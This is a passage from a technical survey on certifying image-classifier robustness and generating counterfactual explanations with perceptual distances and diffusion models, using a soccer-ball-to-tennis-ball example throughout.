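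Such settings are more useful for testing robustness than for making counterfactual images, because most of them describe changes that should not turn one object into another. The tester has to show that no setting within a limit changes the classifier's answer. If a square patch of one colour covers part of a small picture, a program can try every case. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 11,440 possible patches, but one of 224 by 224 has about 3.8 million. No program can try every angle, and correct answers at 30° and 30.00009° don't prove that the classifier is correct at the angles in between.

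Mohapatra and colleagues solve this by writing the edit as extra layers in front of the classifier. The combined network takes the rotation angle as its input, so an existing l_p verifier can bound its output over a range of angles. Without these layers, the verifier would have to cover a pixel ball large enough to contain every rotated image, and that ball would also contain countless images that are not rotations. In tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, the extra layers made the proven limits roughly 100 to 1,000 times as large. Dividing the range of settings into smaller parts raised them by a further 100% to 300%.

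Like a pixel certificate, such a proof shows only that the model's answer stays the same. A certified hue range of 77° could still include a shift that gives a tennis ball the colour of a strawberry.

### Learned perceptual distances

To calculate LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, a program works through several layers of the trained network. At each layer, it takes the list of responses at every position and scales it to length 1. It subtracts the matching list for the other picture and multiplies the differences by the weights fitted to human judgements. Then it squares the results, adds them up, averages over positions and sums over layers:

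LPIPS(x, x₀) = Σ_l (1/N_l) Σ_j ‖w_l ⊙ (y_lj − y⁰_lj)‖₂²

Here l is a layer, j is one of its N_l positions, y and y⁰ are the scaled responses to the two pictures, w_l holds the weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

Many of these responses depend on edges and textures, so removing the black panels and adding a seam would probably increase the LPIPS distance more than a faint, even tint would. A finished tennis ball would then be far from the original under LPIPS too, and a tight limit would still rule it out. LPIPS also compares the responses position by position, so a large rotation of the same soccer ball would count as a change.

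Boreiko and colleagues compared seven classifiers on CIFAR-10, including one trained against a perceptual distance. That classifier's counterfactual images had strong artefacts. It was also less robust than the three classifiers that produced the best images. Under attack at an l_2 budget of 0.5, its accuracy was 62.4%, while theirs ranged from 79.2% to 81.7%.

This result applies only to training with a perceptual distance, because the search for the images used an l_2 budget of 2.5. It also depends on the researchers' visual judgment of the pictures. The average Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), an automatic measure of realism, was about 34 for this classifier and 35 for one of the three they preferred, so it did not reflect the difference they saw.

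### Guiding a diffusion model

A typical diffusion method makes a counterfactual image as follows:

1. Add noise to the original photograph, enough to blur its details but not to erase its layout.
2. Estimate what the noisy picture would look like without the noise.
3. Score this estimate for confidence in the target class and closeness to the original, and calculate how each pixel affects the score.
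4. Remove a little of the noise while shifting the picture in the direction that raises the score. Return to step 2 until no noise is left.

In 2022, Boreiko and colleagues adapted an existing method of this type and used the score

λ_g · log p(target | x̂) − λ_1.5 · ‖x̂ − x₀‖₁.₅^1.5 − λ_LPIPS · LPIPS(x̂, x₀)

where x̂ is the estimated clean picture and x₀ is the original. The first term rewards confidence in the target. The other two penalise distance in pixels and in learned features, and the three λ values set the balance. There is no fixed budget, so a large enough gain in confidence can justify any amount of change.

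How turning the soccer ball into a tennis ball changes the score depends heavily on the balance between λ_g and λ_1.5. Suppose channel values run from 0 to 1 and λ_g is 100. Raising the probability of "tennis ball" from 0.1% to 97% adds about 690 to the score. Repainting the whole ball adds about 27,200 to the l_1.5 total before the root. With λ_1.5 at 0.2, that lowers the score by 5,440, far more than the gain. At 0.025, it lowers the score by 680, and the two nearly cancel out even before LPIPS is included.

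Boreiko and colleagues used both of these values and found that the best one depended on the image. A λ_g of 100 and a λ_1.5 of 0.2 worked best for turning a cougar into a cheetah. The same settings produced nothing meaningful for a fig and a pineapple, which needed a λ_1.5 of 0.025, and no setting worked well for a coral reef and a valley. Many edits changed the background or the entire picture, and others showed no features of the target. Some had black or red dots, and many were slightly blurred.

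The backgrounds may have changed partly because Boreiko and colleagues left out the hand-drawn mask that the original method used to protect them. Their comparison also covered only three edits, and the rival method was their own pixel search. It is therefore weak evidence about what diffusion models can do, though it is good evidence that the settings are hard to choose.

### What newer methods achieve

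Newer methods usually succeed in changing the classifier's answer, at least on the tasks their developers chose. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) brings back the mask but calculates it from the classifier. On ImageNet, each step selects the 10% of pixels to which the target-class probability is most sensitive, widens that area slightly and keeps the rest tied to the original. The score again combines target confidence, learned features and pixel distance, this time under l_1. The program tries weights of 8, 10 and 15 for the confidence term.

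Guo and colleagues compared methods on three pairs of similar ImageNet classes. ACE filters an adversarial attack through a diffusion model, here with an l_1 penalty. DVCE is Augustin and colleagues' 2022 diffusion method, and RCSB confines the edit to a fixed region. Each cell gives the share of edits that made the classifier predict the target class, followed by the FID (lower is better).

| Method | Sorrel and zebra | Persian and Egyptian cat | Cougar and cheetah |
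|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 47.0%, 84.5 | 85.0%, 93.6 | 77.0%, 70.2 |
| DVCE | 57.8%, 33.1 | 98.5%, 46.6 | 99.0%, 46.9 |
| RCSB | 94.7%, 8.0 | 100%, 23.0 | 100%, 17.2 |
| MaskDiME | 99.7%, 32.5 | 100%, 36.2 | 100%, 37.4 |

A sorrel is a reddish-brown horse, so edits between the first pair must add or remove strong black and white markings, like those on the soccer ball. All four methods changed the answer least often on this pair. Colour is a plausible reason, though stripes across a whole animal are also a larger change than a different coat on a cat. MaskDiME did almost as well on this pair as on the others, while RCSB produced more realistic images as measured by FID.

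The soccer ball would be harder for MaskDiME to change than these animals. MaskDiME initially selects 10% of the picture, which is only a fifth of the area of a ball that fills half the picture, so the mask would probably have to be larger. Guo and colleagues also report that noisy gradients can put the mask in the wrong place on ImageNet.

FiRe, the method of Zeng and colleagues, keeps the picture at one noise level and refines it up to 15 times, stopping once the target's probability reaches 85%. It made 1,000 edits of faces in 6.4 minutes, about three times as fast as MaskDiME. When adding or removing smiles in larger face photographs, it changed the classifier's answer in 99.9% of cases with an FID of 1.98, compared with 99.4% and 2.51 for MaskDiME. It also removed signs of pacemakers from chest X-rays, changing the classifier's answer every time.

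Like a budget, the noise level partly limits how much an edit can change the image. FiRe mixes 1 − t parts of the original with t parts of noise. At t = 0.2, only 87.3% of the smile edits changed the answer. At t = 0.8, 99.9% did, but the FID rose to 12.6. Zeng and colleagues chose t = 0.4.

More noise would not remove the soccer ball's panels. FiRe scales channels to between −1 and 1, so at t = 0.4 black and white are still 1.2 apart, three times the standard deviation of the noise. At t = 0.8 the difference in a single pixel is only half the standard deviation, but averaging over 400 pixels of a panel reduces the noise to a tenth of the difference. The panels would therefore remain visible as large dark patches that the guidance would have to remove.

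During training, *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) pairs images from two classes when another network gives them similar internal codes, and learns to move each image towards its partner. For example, it could pair a soccer ball with a tennis ball of similar size and position. The method does not penalise distance in each edit, so changing the soccer ball's black panels would carry no penalty at that stage.

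CounterFlow changed the classifier's answer to the target class in 100% of CIFAR-10 edits, compared with 16% for FastDiME, a faster variant of the method behind MaskDiME. Sevellec and colleagues left MaskDiME out of the comparison because a local mask conflicts with changes that may affect the whole image. They tested only small images, so it is unknown whether CounterFlow could produce a convincing tennis ball at 224 by 224 pixels.

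*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* adds a layer of named features, such as "smiling" or "young", to the diffusion model. A user switches a feature on or off, and the model redraws the picture. When adding smiles, the method changed an external classifier's prediction in 97.9% of cases, compared with 99.8% for a version of DVCE, but its average l_1 change was 31% smaller. For the soccer ball, a user could switch off "black panels" and switch on "yellow" and "seam", but only after someone had chosen those features and labeled the training photographs with them.

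### Faithfulness to the classifier

A high success rate does not show where the features in an edit came from. CounterFlow learns from photographs of the target class, so it could add yellow felt and a curved seam even if the classifier responded only to the colour. In most of the edits that Sevellec and colleagues followed step by step, the classifier's answer changed early. They conclude that most of the steps make the edit plausible rather than change the answer. A viewer who sees only the finished picture cannot tell which features the classifier needed.

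Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, raise a similar objection to DVCE's use of a robust classifier to help explain ordinary ones. DVCE follows the robust classifier more closely where the two classifiers disagree, and they argue that viewers may then attribute to the ordinary classifier what the robust one has learned.

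Their alternative uses a heat map to find the region that matters most to the original label, and discards the classifier's gradient everywhere else. They prove that the trimmed gradient stays within 90° of the full one, so a small enough step along it still raises confidence in the target. But their diffusion model also receives the target class's name as text. Given the text "tennis ball", it can generate one without the classifier, so their objection to the robust helper also applies to the diffusion model.

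A generator can also hide a feature that the classifier responds to. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* tried to add beards to women's faces, a combination that is rare in its training photographs. The version of DVCE changed the classifier's answer in 74.8% of cases. The concept-based method did so in only 1.3%, because it mostly left the faces without beards. The paper presents this as consistency with the data, but it is misleading as an explanation, because the classifier did recognise beards on women when DVCE drew them. For the same reason, a generator might fail to draw a yellow ball with black panels, although that picture would directly test whether colour alone is enough.

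Pixel search does not have this problem, because every change comes from the classifier's own gradient. But it works only with robust classifiers, so researchers usually still need a generator to explain an ordinary one.

Researchers could separate the generator's contribution from the classifier's by altering colours. They could turn every tennis ball in the training photographs blue, train a classifier on those photographs, and then make the edit with a generator trained on ordinary ones. If the ball came out yellow, the colour would have come from the generator.

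### Closeness is not enough

Bender and colleagues argue that both camps focus too much on small changes and realistic pictures. They adopt three other goals from 1993 work on expert systems. An explanation should have fidelity, meaning that it describes what the classifier really does. It should be understandable, so it should change only a few recognisable features. It should also be sufficient, giving someone enough information to act on. They value an ugly picture that reveals the right features over a beautiful one that does not. By that standard, the soccer ball edit could be a useful explanation if it showed what had raised the classifier's confidence, even though nobody would call the result a tennis ball.

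They also warn that a realistic edit can still produce an adversarial example. A classifier can have local quirks even among realistic pictures, and a search for the smallest realistic change may find one instead of a feature that matters in general. Their method therefore trains a smoother copy of the classifier and follows the copy's gradients, but stops only when the original classifier's prediction changes. However, the copy may miss features that only the original uses.

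To make the explanation sufficient, the method produces several edits and prevents each new one from repeating the last. If the first edit removes a person's bow tie, the next has to change something else, such as the hat. For the soccer ball, the method could produce one edit that adds yellow and another that adds a seam. Together, these edits would reveal more about the classifier than a single edit that produces a complete tennis ball.

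The quirks that Bender and colleagues describe are also a reason to certify robustness among realistic pictures. The layers that Mohapatra and colleagues put in front of a classifier can be arbitrarily complicated, as long as the verifier can bound their activation functions. In principle, they could include the part of a generator that turns its internal code into a picture. A proof over a range of codes would then cover changes of pose or lighting that nobody has written down as a formula, although such bounds tend to loosen as networks get deeper. The proof would still cover only pictures the generator can produce, which might not include a yellow ball with black panels.
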